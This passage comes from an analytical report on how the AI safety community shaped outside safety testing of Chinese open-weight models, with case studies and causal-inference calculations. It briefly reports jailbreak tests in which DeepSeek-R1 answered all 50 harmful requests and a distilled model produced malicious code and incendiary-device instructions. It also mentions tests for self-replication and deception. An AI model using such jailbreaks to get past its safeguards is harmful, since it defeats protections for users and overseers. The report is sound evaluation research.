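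Cisco and researchers from the University of Pennsylvania published a test of DeepSeek-R1 on 31 January 2025, eleven days after the model's release. They took 50 harmful requests at random from a benchmark and used an automated method to find jailbreaks, wordings that get a model to ignore its safety training. R1 answered all 50, while OpenAI's o1-preview answered 26 per cent of the requests it was given.

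Cisco's test isn't a pure example of testing without the community, because it used the HarmBench benchmark and would have looked different without it. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues released HarmBench in 2024 with the Center for AI Safety, which belongs to the community. The benchmark contains several hundred harmful requests and an automated check of whether a model has complied.

Cisco's test probably would still have happened, because fifty harmful requests are not hard to write. CAISI later wrote its own requests for GLM-5.2. Using a known benchmark saved Cisco some work and let others compare their results with Cisco's. The community contributed to the test, but its absence would more likely have changed the wording of the requests than the main finding.

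Palo Alto Networks, another security company, published its test a day before Cisco did. Its researchers used three jailbreaking techniques on a distilled model, a smaller one trained on the answers of DeepSeek's model, and got it to produce malicious code and instructions for making incendiary devices. The company had developed two of the techniques itself and Microsoft researchers had developed the third, so the community made no obvious contribution to this test.

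CAISI reached a similar conclusion eight months later. It found that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak. CAISI's result was more thorough and carried a government's authority, but security companies had already shown that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, so they deserve the credit for the basic finding in this part of the report.

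Companies were still testing Chinese models in 2026, after the novelty of DeepSeek had worn off. eWeek reported on 29 June that Semgrep and Graphistry had tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on 16 June. CAISI dated its own assessment 8 July but did not release it until 17 July, a month after the model came out.

| Tester | Model | Days from release to publication | What it measured | Known link to the community |
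|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | A model distilled from DeepSeek's | 10, counting from R1 | Resistance to jailbreaks | None |
| Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania | DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | Resistance to jailbreaks | Used HarmBench |
| Semgrep | GLM-5.2 | 13 at most | Finding access flaws in software | None |
| Graphistry | GLM-5.2 | 13 at most | Investigating security incidents | None |
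| Lee and Brumley, Carnegie Mellon | GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 | Not traced | Turning software flaws into attacks | Credits from Anthropic, for running its own models |

These testers were fast, and the companies published before both METR and CAISI. But all five tests were narrow, each covering only one kind of security problem. None measured whether a model could copy itself, deceive the people overseeing it or work alone for long periods. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report was much broader, so the agency could say roughly how far the model lagged behind American ones.

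These five examples are not a representative sample. Companies are more likely to publish striking results than dull ones, and some may have tested autonomy for private clients. Without METR, they would also have had more opportunity to offer such tests. Still, if commercial demand for public tests of self-replication had been strong, at least a few companies would probably have offered them by 2026. The comparison group therefore suggests that the community had a large influence on what testers measured and a small influence on how soon they started.

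### CAISI after two renamings and three directors

In a natural experiment, events outside a researcher's control change one factor and leave others alone, so the researcher can see the effect of that change. CAISI's history is close enough to a natural experiment to be useful. The Trump administration changed the agency's name and then its leaders, while the agency kept testing Chinese models for some time.

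The renaming in 2025 changed the agency's stated purpose more than its job. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described an early draft of the announcement in which the responsibilities stayed largely the same. The administration chose a final name without the word "safety", and NIST (2025) confirmed the new centre would remain part of NIST. Lutnick said that safety standards, which he associated with censorship, would no longer hold innovators back. Within six months, though, the agency had evaluated models from DeepSeek and Moonshot.

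The change of director in April 2026 is a closer test of the community's influence. The Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. Working for those companies would not by itself place him in the community, but he falls inside the broad boundary because at OpenAI he was lead author on a well-known 2023 paper about how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

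Accounts differ on whether Burns ever started. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported on 23 April that the department picked someone else while Burns was still "in the onboarding process". MeriTalk, citing the *Washington Post*, wrote that officials asked him to resign as director after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the administration. According to a November Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), he was hired and fired within days. By any of these accounts, he had little time to affect the agency's tests.

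His replacement, Chris Fall, had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science, held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research for the government. Nothing in that record ties him to the safety community. On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that he was leaving after three months, and Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* quotes an official who said the appointment was always meant to be temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

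Three reports on Chinese models appeared in this period, but only one is a good test of what a director without community ties would do:

- CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May, about a week after Fall's selection. It had run the tests in April, so he inherited the work.
- CAISI both tested GLM-5.2 and published the results while Fall was in charge.
- The joint assessment of Kimi K3 with Britain appeared on 23 July, three days after the news of Fall's resignation.

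The GLM-5.2 assessment shows that CAISI did not need a director from the community to test a Chinese model and publish the result. The Kimi K3 assessment suggests that it could do the same without a permanent director, at least for a few days. The two reports are a good reason to lower any estimate that credits the community with CAISI's tests because of who ran the agency.

They are much weaker evidence about the community's earlier influence, which could outlast a change of director because the staff and methods remained. Fall took over a team that knew how to evaluate models, and the team kept using the same software, Inspect. CAISI had also committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing DeepSeek V4's results, which is good scientific practice but meant that a new director could hardly have changed the tests in his first week.

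Officials had also settled much of the agenda before Fall became director. When the administration renamed the agency in June 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation praised its attention to risks from both domestic and foreign models. Learning how much the community's people and methods mattered would require replacing the staff and tools while keeping the same director and orders, which nobody has done.

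Even the director's effect is hard to isolate. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), at about the time Fall took over, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the agency: Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. They may have decided which models to test, in which case Fall's background would have mattered little.

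### What has happened since August 2026

Events after the Kimi K3 assessment have weakened the case that security demand alone would produce a testing norm. Hsiao (2026) reported in June, in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, that the administration had told the agency to stop publishing reports on leading models. The two July reports seemed to contradict this, or at least to show that Chinese models were an exception. But by August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press reported that the agency no longer published its research.

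The agency has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it still has orders to test Chinese models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists evaluating "adversary" systems and searching them for hidden backdoors among the agency's tasks. The agency is supposed to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The list does not mention self-replication or loss of control.

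CAISSI is still publishing some work. NIST's recent news includes CAISSI's guidance on responding to incidents during AI training and a draft on measuring "uplift", meaning how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. But that news includes no assessment of a Chinese model after Kimi K3. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing American models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

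One reading is that a government acting mainly for security reasons prefers to keep its results to itself. It may still be testing every major Chinese model, and readers would have no way to know. If so, national-security demand could largely replace the community in getting these models tested, but would do much less to make the scores public.

CAISI may also be publishing less because it is short of money, staff and leadership, whatever its superiors want. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has lost staff. As of November it had no permanent director, and Reuters reported in October that three of its senior officials were due to move to the White House. Either way, the community's earlier influence on CAISI did not protect publication once the administration lost interest in it.

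### Low, middle and high cases

The figures below are estimates based on judgment. They use the narrow boundary around the community and cover outside tests, up to the end of 2026, of models from developers with few ties to it. "Low" means the community made little difference. Under the broad boundary, the scenario without the community excludes more people, including Geoffrey Irving at UK AISI, so a reader who prefers that boundary should lean towards the high case.

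| Question | Quantity to estimate | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would a tester exist? | Chance that nobody would have published broad tests of these models regularly | 5% | 15% | 40% |
| When? | Delay before such tests began | 1 month | 7 months | 18 months |
| What would it test? | Share of autonomy and deception tests that would be missing | 30% | 65% | 90% |
| What would it test? | Share of hacking tests that would be missing | 0% | 10% | 25% |
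| How well? | Share of a typical test's useful information that would be lost | 5% | 15% | 35% |

The chance that nobody would have published broad tests is fairly low because many parties wanted them. Congress has long worried about Chinese technology, and the administration ordered tests of Chinese models. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Still, the chance isn't close to zero, because no company in the comparison group tested more than one kind of risk. In the high case, there would have been no American institute in 2025, the order to examine Chinese models would have gone to the intelligence agencies, and the results would have stayed classified.

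Britain's experience is a rough guide to the delay, since its taskforce needed about a year to become a team that mainly ran tests. If the United States had started from nothing after R1 appeared in January 2025 and moved at the same pace, it would have had a working team in early 2026, about four months after CAISI's report on DeepSeek. If it had waited for the Action Plan in July, the delay would have been about ten months. The middle case lies between the two. The low case assumes that NIST could have reassigned experienced staff at once, and the high case assumes that a small budget and competition from AI companies would have slowed recruitment.

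The community probably made its largest difference to what testers measured. Of the outside tests discussed here, only METR's included self-replication. The low case is 30 per cent because companies that buy AI agents want to know how long a task an agent can finish, so someone else might eventually have produced a measure like METR's time horizon. The high case is 90 per cent because few people would think of testing whether a model can copy itself to a new server unless they already feared losing control of it. These large shares apply to only a few tests.

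The community had less influence on hacking tests, and that influence faded as CAISI dropped the benchmarks the community had paid for. A loss of 25 per cent would require that most of the 2025 hacking results depended on those benchmarks and that nobody would have replaced them quickly.

The quality figures are the weakest in the table, since no agreed unit exists for how informative a test is. The low case is based on NIST's habits. Because NIST drafts rules for valid benchmarks, it would probably have checked its set-up against the developer's own scores whoever worked there, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4. In the high case, readers would have had to rely on tests like Cisco's, which used 50 requests from a single benchmark. They would not have had METR's comparisons with the time human experts need, or perhaps its checks for memorised answers and cheating.

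The high cases in different rows are also linked, because without an American institute in 2025, tests would probably have been both later and worse. New evidence could therefore shift several of them at once. For example, if CAISSI resumed publishing broad assessments of Chinese models under White House management, with new staff and its own software, the high cases for existence and quality would both look too high.

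## Checking whether the tests changed developers' own practice

A government can use an outside test to decide which models its agencies may buy, and a security team can use one to prepare for better-equipped attackers. Britain's AISI found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro could hack about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders can use those figures to plan even if nobody at Z.ai or DeepSeek reads them.

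If the two companies test and release their models as they would have anyway, the safety community has not influenced their norms, no matter how many of the outside tests it made possible.

### A scale of evidence

The scale below lists kinds of developer behaviour, from the weakest evidence that outside tests influenced the developer to the strongest.

| Level | What happened | What an estimator can infer |
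|---|---|---|
| 1 | An outsider tested the developer's model | Nothing yet about the developer |
| 2 | The developer replied in public | Its staff knew about the test |
| 3 | It published comparable results of its own | It saw some benefit in giving readers such results |
| 4 | It ran the same tests before a release | It had the results in time to act on them |
| 5 | It changed a release because of the tests | The tests affected a decision |

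A developer can publish its own test results without first commenting on outside tests. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) covered Semgrep's and Graphistry's tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment for the article, but seven weeks later it published hacking scores for its next model.

Levels 3 and 4 don't establish the cause, since a company may publish a score because customers want it or because it is flattering. Level 5 is the hardest to establish because it requires evidence of the company's reasons. For an open-weight model, the most important release is the publication of the weights, because the company can't recall downloaded copies the way it can restrict a model on its own servers.

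### What the developers have published

DeepSeek published a detailed safety evaluation of R1 in September 2025, alongside the *Nature* version of its R1 paper. The evaluation compared R1 with other models on six public safety benchmarks, including HarmBench, the set of harmful requests that Cisco had used against R1 that January. On HarmBench, R1 scored 89.3 out of 100 for safety with the filter that DeepSeek uses on its own service and 35.0 without it. OpenAI's o1 scored 84.0. DeepSeek attributed R1's lower score mainly to copyright-related requests, such as those for song lyrics. The lower score applies to anyone who downloads the weights, because they get the model without the filter.

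The Center for AI Safety helped create HarmBench, one of six benchmarks DeepSeek used in its own testing, so the safety community made a documented but modest contribution to that testing. The journal may also have influenced DeepSeek's decision to publish more than any outside tester did. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek's researchers added details about the model's safety in response to reviewers' comments. A reviewer might have asked for them after reading about Cisco's test, but there is no evidence of that.

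Chinese regulation also seems to have influenced DeepSeek's in-house tests. The company wrote 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, on 28 topics that include gambling, pornography, cults and threats to national security. A content regulator would care about most of these topics. The company's filter uses another DeepSeek model to check suspicious conversations against a list of rules, one of which requires answers to comply with local policies and laws. The evaluation covers the filter, public benchmarks, the in-house questions, other languages and jailbreaks, but not self-replication or long autonomous tasks, which are METR's main concerns.

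DeepSeek may have tested for those risks privately. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news, carried a story in 2025 saying that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for self-replication and hacking ability. The story relied on one unnamed person, and DeepSeek disclosed no findings, dates or model names. This evidence is too weak to move DeepSeek up the scale.

Z.ai's practice changed more visibly. In its July 2026 report, CAISI noted that Z.ai had published no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on hacking, agent security or safeguards. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, four weeks after the report came out. The model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, gives Z.ai's scores for three hacking benchmarks. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known software flaws, and ExploitGym and ExploitBench test whether it can turn flaws into attacks. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench,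 more than twice GLM-5.2's 24.4.

Z.ai also delayed publishing the weights. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company planned to publish them about two weeks later, after completing security assessments and strengthening its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said that to his knowledge no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

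Z.ai ran ExploitGym on its own model and on two competitors' models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. This made Z.ai, a developer with few ties to the AI safety community, an outside tester of dangerous capabilities. Its motive was presumably commercial, since it used the results to compare its model with the others.

Moonshot had a better opportunity than Z.ai to act on a government test. The British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's own deadline for publishing the weights. NIST reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out cyberattacks. TechInformed reported that Moonshot then published the weights under a licence whose special conditions concern commercial hosting and branding. Moonshot does publish some hacking results, such as a CyberGym score it reported for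 a Kimi model in 2026.

The grades below are judgments. They are also minimums, because a single overlooked technical report could raise any of them.

| Developer | Level | Main evidence | What would raise the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3, for safeguards only | HarmBench results for R1 | Confirmation of the private tests |
| Z.ai | 4 | ExploitBench results for GLM-5.3 before it published the weights | Proof that outside tests led to the delay |
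| Moonshot | 3, on a different hacking benchmark | A CyberGym score | A change to a release after a test |
| Alibaba | 1 | METR and Z.ai tested Qwen models | Published dangerous-capability results for Qwen |

xAI is missing from the table because of its working links with METR. Even if it ran the same tests as outsiders do, an estimator could not easily tell whether it had learned to do so from an outside test or from direct contact.

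### Testing one causal claim

Why Z.ai changed matters because the company is the most promising case for the safety community's indirect influence. Social scientists use a method called process tracing to check a causal claim about a single case. They ask what must be true if the claim is right, and what evidence would be hard to explain if it were wrong.

Suppose a customer claims that her letter persuaded a shop to open on Sundays. Her claim is false if the letter arrived after the shop changed its hours, but an earlier arrival would prove very little. A diary entry in which the owner gives the letter as the reason would be much stronger evidence. The lack of an entry would not refute her, since few shop owners keep such diaries.

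The two government assessments published in July 2026 may have led Z.ai to publish hacking results for GLM-5.3 and to delay releasing the model's weights. These two decisions are best considered separately.

#### The decision to publish hacking results

The governments used ExploitBench in July and Z.ai used it in August, so the governments' tests could have prompted Z.ai's. They could not have prompted Z.ai to start testing its models' hacking ability, because it had already run CyberGym on an earlier model and described the set-up on that model's page, *GLM-5*. CAISI was right that Z.ai had published no hacking scores for GLM-5.2. At most, the governments could have led the company to resume publishing such scores and to add harder tests.

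Z.ai could also have learned about ExploitBench elsewhere. Lee and Brumley had made it public in May, with results for Z.ai's GLM 5.1. Anthropic had worked with them to measure its Mythos Preview model, and Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a competitor to the Mythos models. In the same article, Anthropic reported results on SCONE-bench, a test of attacks on digital contracts that it had developed with MATS and its own fellowship programme. Z.ai did not use SCONE-bench, although it is the only one of the two benchmarks with a documented link to the safety community.

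Z.ai may well have copied the ExploitBench scores it listed for comparison with GLM-5.3. It gave 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 32.2 for Kimi K3, which round to the 24 and 32 per cent that the governments had published. Separate runs would probably have differed more, since CAISI's own July report gave GLM-5.2 only 21.4. In its notes on ExploitBench, Z.ai also describes running GLM-5.3 but not the other models.

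The match may mean that someone at Z.ai had read the government assessment, but Z.ai could also have used the public leaderboard from which Epoch AI takes its ExploitBench results. An archived copy of the leaderboard from early August would help settle this. If it had no score for Kimi K3, the match would be hard to explain without the government assessment. Even then, Z.ai might have planned to run ExploitBench anyway and used the governments' figures only to fill out its table.

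Z.ai's methods give no sign of CAISI's influence. Z.ai ran ExploitBench in Anthropic's Claude Code with the benchmark's official settings, whereas CAISI had rewritten the benchmark for Inspect. The GLM-5.3 page also leaves two of the three gaps that CAISI had noted: it reports no results on agent security or safeguards. A company responding to CAISI's report would have had good reason to fill all three.

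Marketing partly explains which results Z.ai publishes. It reported a CyberGym score of 84.5 per cent for GLM-5.3, the highest of the eight models it compared, and 77.2 for GLM-5.2, the lowest. It had published nothing on hacking when it released GLM-5.2. A testing norm would require it to publish poor results as well as good ones. But Z.ai also published GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score, even though Anthropic's Fable 5 scored higher, at 78.0, so it was not only choosing tests that it won.

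#### The decision to delay the weights

Z.ai said it needed the delay to test and strengthen its controls because GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On the model's page, the company wrote that this ability had grown faster than it expected. Z.ai could have discovered that from its own tests, without help from CAISI.

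The new safeguards fit CAISI's findings to some extent. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved developing exploits, and the model never refused. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. But any company worried about hackers would probably have done something similar.

Anthropic's example better explains the form the delay took. In April, Anthropic had restricted Mythos to selected organisations through a scheme called Project Glasswing. Z.ai likewise gave chosen security partners early access, and Baptista and Chen noticed that its announcement echoed Anthropic's language. If Anthropic is part of the safety community, as some readers will think, the community may have influenced Z.ai, but through a competitor's example rather than an outside test. An estimator should record that influence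 separately so that the outside testers don't get credit for Anthropic's release policy.

The prospect of government regulation may also have influenced the delay. In July, Shen (2026) reported in the *South China Morning Post* that policy analysts thought Beijing might soon restrict open-weight models. One of them, Mark Witzke, suggested that China could decide the most capable models were too dangerous to release openly. By August, the Trump administration also seemed to be considering rules for open models. A voluntary two-week delay is an easy way to look responsible before regulators act. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, had also promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to assess its most advanced models for severe risks, but that promise alone cannot explain why the company delayed GLM-5.3 and not GLM-5.2.

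Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights even though a government test just before they were due had produced an unwelcome finding about the model's safeguards. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights although no government had published a test of that model. If government tests were the main cause of delays, Moonshot would have been more likely than Z.ai to wait. GLM-5.3 was much better than Kimi K3 at developing exploits, which suggests that the model's ability mattered more. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the delay as a temporary precaution, in contrast to the lasting restrictions that OpenAI and Anthropic place on their most capable hacking models.

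On this evidence, there is perhaps a 20 per cent chance that the July assessments made a real difference to Z.ai's choice of published tests, and nearer a 10 per cent chance that they affected the delay. Both figures are judgments. The community's share of the credit would be smaller still, because none of its money is known to have paid for the hacking tests in either assessment.

### Chinese evaluators as another route

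A Chinese developer may pay more attention to a Chinese tester than to METR or CAISI. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory described tests in seven areas, including hacking, deception, self-replication and AI research without human control. The laboratory used "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as thresholds no model should cross. Digitimes reports that the laboratory drew attention to DeepSeek's V3-0324 and R1-0528 models and warned that AI systems might copy themselves to other machines without human oversight.

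METR was therefore not the only organisation to cover self-replication in 2025. The earlier middle estimate was that 65 per cent of autonomy and deception tests would be missing without the safety community. That estimate is too high if the Shanghai laboratory would have run its tests anyway.

However, the laboratory's independence from the community is doubtful. It based the tests on a framework it had written with Concordia AI, a consultancy that falls inside the broad boundary because it works on risks such as self-replication. Whether Concordia also falls inside the narrow boundary depends on its founders and funders, who should be listed as "unknown" until someone has traced them. The laboratory's list of risks also resembles the risks Western safety organisations had been testing for since 2023, though its researchers could have taken the topics from OpenAI's or Anthropic's published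 policies.

The community could therefore have influenced DeepSeek indirectly, through Concordia and then the Shanghai laboratory. The story about DeepSeek's private tests fits this, because self-replication and hacking are both on the laboratory's list. But METR had also included both in its tests of DeepSeek, so we can't tell from the topics which tester DeepSeek was following, if any.

Concordia could also make the two routes harder to distinguish. Its staff work in Beijing and can presumably meet Chinese developers much more easily than METR's can. If they advise Z.ai or DeepSeek, and Concordia counts as part of the community, then the community is influencing those developers directly. The two companies would then be more closely tied to the community than they appear from abroad, and an estimator who used only English-language sources would probably miss those ties.

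### How much to infer from silence

The public record is missing the most important details. Z.ai has not said who decided to delay GLM-5.3 or which reports they had read. Its model page includes hacking scores but no results from the safety assessment that was supposed to justify the delay. DeepSeek has not published the private tests it reportedly ran.

Chinese companies have a reason not to publish such results. Digitimes reports that they tend to avoid publicising risks because regulators and investors are less likely to accept a risky model. DeepSeek also discloses little about matters unrelated to risk. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave it zero both for disclosing which public datasets it had used and for describing how it collected data from the web. So its silence about outside tests doesn't show whether they changed its practice.

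A calculation with invented numbers shows how little such silence should change an estimate. Let p be the chance, before looking at the record, that outside tests changed a company's practice. Let a be the chance that the company would stay silent if they had, and b the chance that it would stay silent if they had not. After finding no public statement, the chance that the tests changed its practice is

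p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the tests changed a company's practice, and a 95 per cent chance that the company would stay silent if they had not. A secretive company might stay silent 80 per cent of the time even if they had, so its silence lowers the estimate only from 20 to about 17 per cent. A company that usually explains its decisions might stay silent only 20 per cent of the time if they had, so its silence would lower the estimate to 5 per cent.

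## Calculating the change in the estimate and dividing the credit

An estimate of the safety community's influence on a developer has to combine the chance that an outside test takes place with the chance that the test changes what the developer does. The following made-up example shows how to combine them, using numbers that keep the arithmetic simple.

The outcome is that one developer with few ties to the community adopts dangerous-capability testing. The community can bring this about directly, through its own contact with the developer, or indirectly, through an outside tester it helped to shape.

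| Illustrative input | With the community | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a capable tester exists | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Chance that such a tester tests for dangerous capabilities | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance of an outside test (the two multiplied) | 0.72 | 0.30 |

If a test takes place, it leads to adoption with probability 0.1. Direct contact does so with probability 0.02, and other causes, such as regulation or customer demand, do so with probability 0.2. The three are independent.

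### The estimate with and without the indirect route

The developer fails to adopt testing only if every possible cause fails, so the easiest way to find the chance of adoption is to multiply the chances of failure and subtract the result from 1. Let q be the chance of an outside test, and let d be 1 if the community has direct contact with the developer and 0 if it does not. Then:

P(adoption) = 1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.1q) × (1 − 0.02d)

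Without the community, q is 0.30 and d is 0, so the chance of adoption is 1 − 0.8 × 0.97, or 0.224. Adding one route at a time, and then both together, gives the community's effect through each.

| Routes at work | q | d | Chance of adoption | Gain over no community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 | 0 | 0.2240 | – |
| Direct alone | 0.30 | 1 | 0.2395 | 0.0155 |
| Indirect alone | 0.72 | 0 | 0.2576 | 0.0336 |
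| Both | 0.72 | 1 | 0.2724 | 0.0484 |

The community's estimated effect is 0.0155 if we count only direct contact. Including the indirect route roughly triples it to 0.0484. Of 1,000 such developers, about 48 would then adopt testing because of the community, rather than about 16. Another 224 would adopt it without the community, so even by the larger estimate, most adoption would have other causes.

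The two separate gains add up to 0.0491, slightly more than the 0.0484 for both routes together, because the sum counts twice the few cases in which direct contact and the extra outside test would each have been enough. The error is tiny here because each route rarely succeeds, but it would be large if each led to adoption half the time.

Crediting the community with every test that takes place causes a much bigger error. The indirect gain in adoption is 0.08 times the difference in q, or 0.8 × 0.1 × (0.72 − 0.30) = 0.0336. Someone who takes the participation view, which credits the community for whatever its people had a part in, would leave out the subtraction and get 0.08 × 0.72 = 0.0576. That is about 1.7 times the correct figure, because it includes tests that others would have run.

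### A general formula for the indirect route

The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out how to separate direct from indirect effects when causes do not simply add up. His example in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) is a drug that gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. To isolate the drug's indirect effect, Pearl imagines withholding the drug from a patient but giving her as much aspirin as she would have taken on the drug. Any change in her condition must then come from the aspirin.

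The same device works for testing. Imagine that the community has no contact with the developer, but that outside tests are as likely as they are with the community in the world. The resulting change in the chance of adoption is the natural indirect effect (NIE). In the simplest case, Pearl's formula is:

NIE = Σ_z E(Y | x*, z) × [P(z | x) − P(z | x*)]

Here x is the world with the community and x* the world without it. Y is 1 if the developer adopts testing, z is 1 if an outside test takes place, and each is 0 otherwise. For each value of z, the formula multiplies the chance of adoption without direct contact by the change in that value's probability, then adds the results.

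Without direct contact, the chance of adoption is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28 if a test takes place and 0.20 if it does not. The community raises the chance of a test by 0.42, so the natural indirect effect is (0.28 − 0.20) × 0.42 = 0.0336, as in the table.

The formula becomes useful when there are more than two possibilities. For instance, z could take one value for no test, another for a hacking test and a third for a test of both hacking and autonomy, each with its own chance of leading to adoption.

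Statisticians define the indirect effect in more than one way. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) leaves the direct route switched on while the chance of a test changes, so that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. The indirect effect in the example is then 0.2724 − 0.2395 = 0.0329 instead of 0.0336. *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (Pearl, 2014) describes Pearl's version as the part of an effect that the indirect route is enough to explain, and the total minus the direct effect as the part owed to that route.

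The difference matters when the routes depend on each other. Suppose a developer's engineers ignore outside reports unless someone they know in the safety community explains them, and contact alone would never persuade the developer. With the other inputs unchanged, Pearl's indirect effect is zero, because a test achieves nothing without contact, while the textbook's is still 0.0336. Pearl's version is better suited to developers with few ties to the community, because they usually have no contact who could explain the report.

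The simple formula also assumes that nothing else causes both the test and the adoption. A security scare could lead a government to order tests of a Chinese model and also make the developer more careful because it expects new rules. An estimator who compared tested developers with untested ones would then credit the test with caution that the scare had caused. The formula should use the chance of adoption if someone had run the test for an unrelated reason, and an estimator usually has to judge that chance.

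### How the result changes with the inputs

The indirect effect depends heavily on how much testing would have happened anyway. Another cause, such as national-security demand, might be strong enough to produce most tests without the community. In that case, a tester would exist with probability 0.85 and test for dangerous capabilities with probability 0.7. If the other cause is weak, both probabilities would be 0.2.

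| Illustrative case | Chance of a test without the community | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Both routes | Both routes ÷ direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 0.30 | 0.034 | 0.016 | 0.048 | 3.1 |
| Strong rival origin | 0.595 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.025 | 1.7 |
| Weak rival origin | 0.04 | 0.054 | 0.016 | 0.069 | 4.3 |
| Tests never change developers | 0.30 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 1.0 |

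The error in the participation view also depends on how strong the rival is. If the rival is weak, nearly every test depends on the community, so crediting the community with all of them overstates its indirect effect by only 6 per cent. If the rival is strong, the same method gives a figure almost six times too high.

A single estimate can also hide large differences between kinds of test. The earlier middle judgments were that 65 per cent of autonomy and deception tests, but only 10 per cent of hacking tests, would be missing without the community. If the chance of a test is 0.72 with the community, the chance without it would be 0.252 for autonomy and 0.648 for hacking. Multiplying each difference by 0.08 gives an indirect effect of 0.037 for autonomy tests and 0.006 for hacking tests. Using the autonomy figure for a developer that had reacted only to a hacking score would overstate the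 community's effect more than sixfold.

The chance that a test brings adoption, 0.1 in the example, affects the result just as much and is harder to check. It is easy to confuse with the chance that a test was responsible once a developer is known to have changed. In the example, a tested developer has a 0.28 chance of adopting, compared with 0.20 without the test. If it adopts, the chance that the test made the difference is therefore 0.08 ÷ 0.28, or 29 per cent.

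That is higher than the 20 per cent judged plausible for the July assessments' influence on Z.ai's choice of published tests, even though Z.ai is the most promising case. The chance that a test leads to adoption would have to be about 0.06 to produce 20 per cent. The indirect effect would then be 0.021, and including it would multiply the estimate by 2.3 instead of 3.1. The input of 0.1 is therefore probably high, although the judgment about Z.ai concerned a narrower change than adopting a whole programme of tests.

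With the other inputs unchanged, the indirect route contributes more than the direct one if a test leads to adoption at least 5 per cent of the time. Below that rate, an estimator who ignored outside tests would still miss some of the community's effect, but less than half.

### Tests that would have happened later

In all these cases an outside test either takes place or does not, but often the community's absence would only have delayed it. An estimate overstates the community's effect if it counts a delayed test as one that never happened, and misses the effect entirely if it ignores the delay.

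An estimator can avoid both errors by calculating the effect month by month. In each month, the indirect effect is 0.08 times the amount by which the community raises the chance that a test has taken place by then. Averaging these monthly effects over a fixed period gives a figure on the same scale as before, as long as any adoption follows soon after the test and lasts.

This calculation assumes that without the community, broad tests would have begun seven months later, the middle estimate, with no other change. With the community, a test takes place at the start with probability 0.72. Without it, the probability is zero for seven months and 0.72 from then on. The monthly effect is 0.08 × 0.72 = 0.0576 during the delay and zero afterwards. Averaged over three years, the effect is 0.0576 × 7 ÷ 36 = 0.011. Counting the delayed test as missing for all three years would give 0.0576, about five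 times too high.

The length of the period makes a large difference. Over one year instead of three, the same delay comes to 0.0576 × 7 ÷ 12 = 0.034, as much as the indirect effect in the main example. Over ten years it comes to only 0.003. An estimate that includes delays therefore means little without a stated period.

Delay and permanent loss can also occur together. If the chance of a test happening without the community were zero for seven months and 0.30 after that, the average indirect effect over three years would be 0.038, compared with 0.034 if the tests had started on time.

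If the harm happens at a particular moment, such as when a developer publishes a model's weights, a test that comes a month too late may be useless for that model. For such developers, it is better to measure the delay by the number of releases that fell within it than by months.

### Dividing the credit among three parties

The difference of 0.42 is how much the community raised the chance of a test. Governments and academics can make the same calculation for themselves, but the results will not add up to the 0.72 they achieved together.

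To see why, let C stand for the community, S for the state and A for academics. The illustrative figures below give the chance that a dangerous-capability test would have happened if only the named parties had taken part. The chance is zero if nobody took part.

| Parties taking part | Chance of a test |
|---|---|
| C | 0.20 |
| S | 0.15 |
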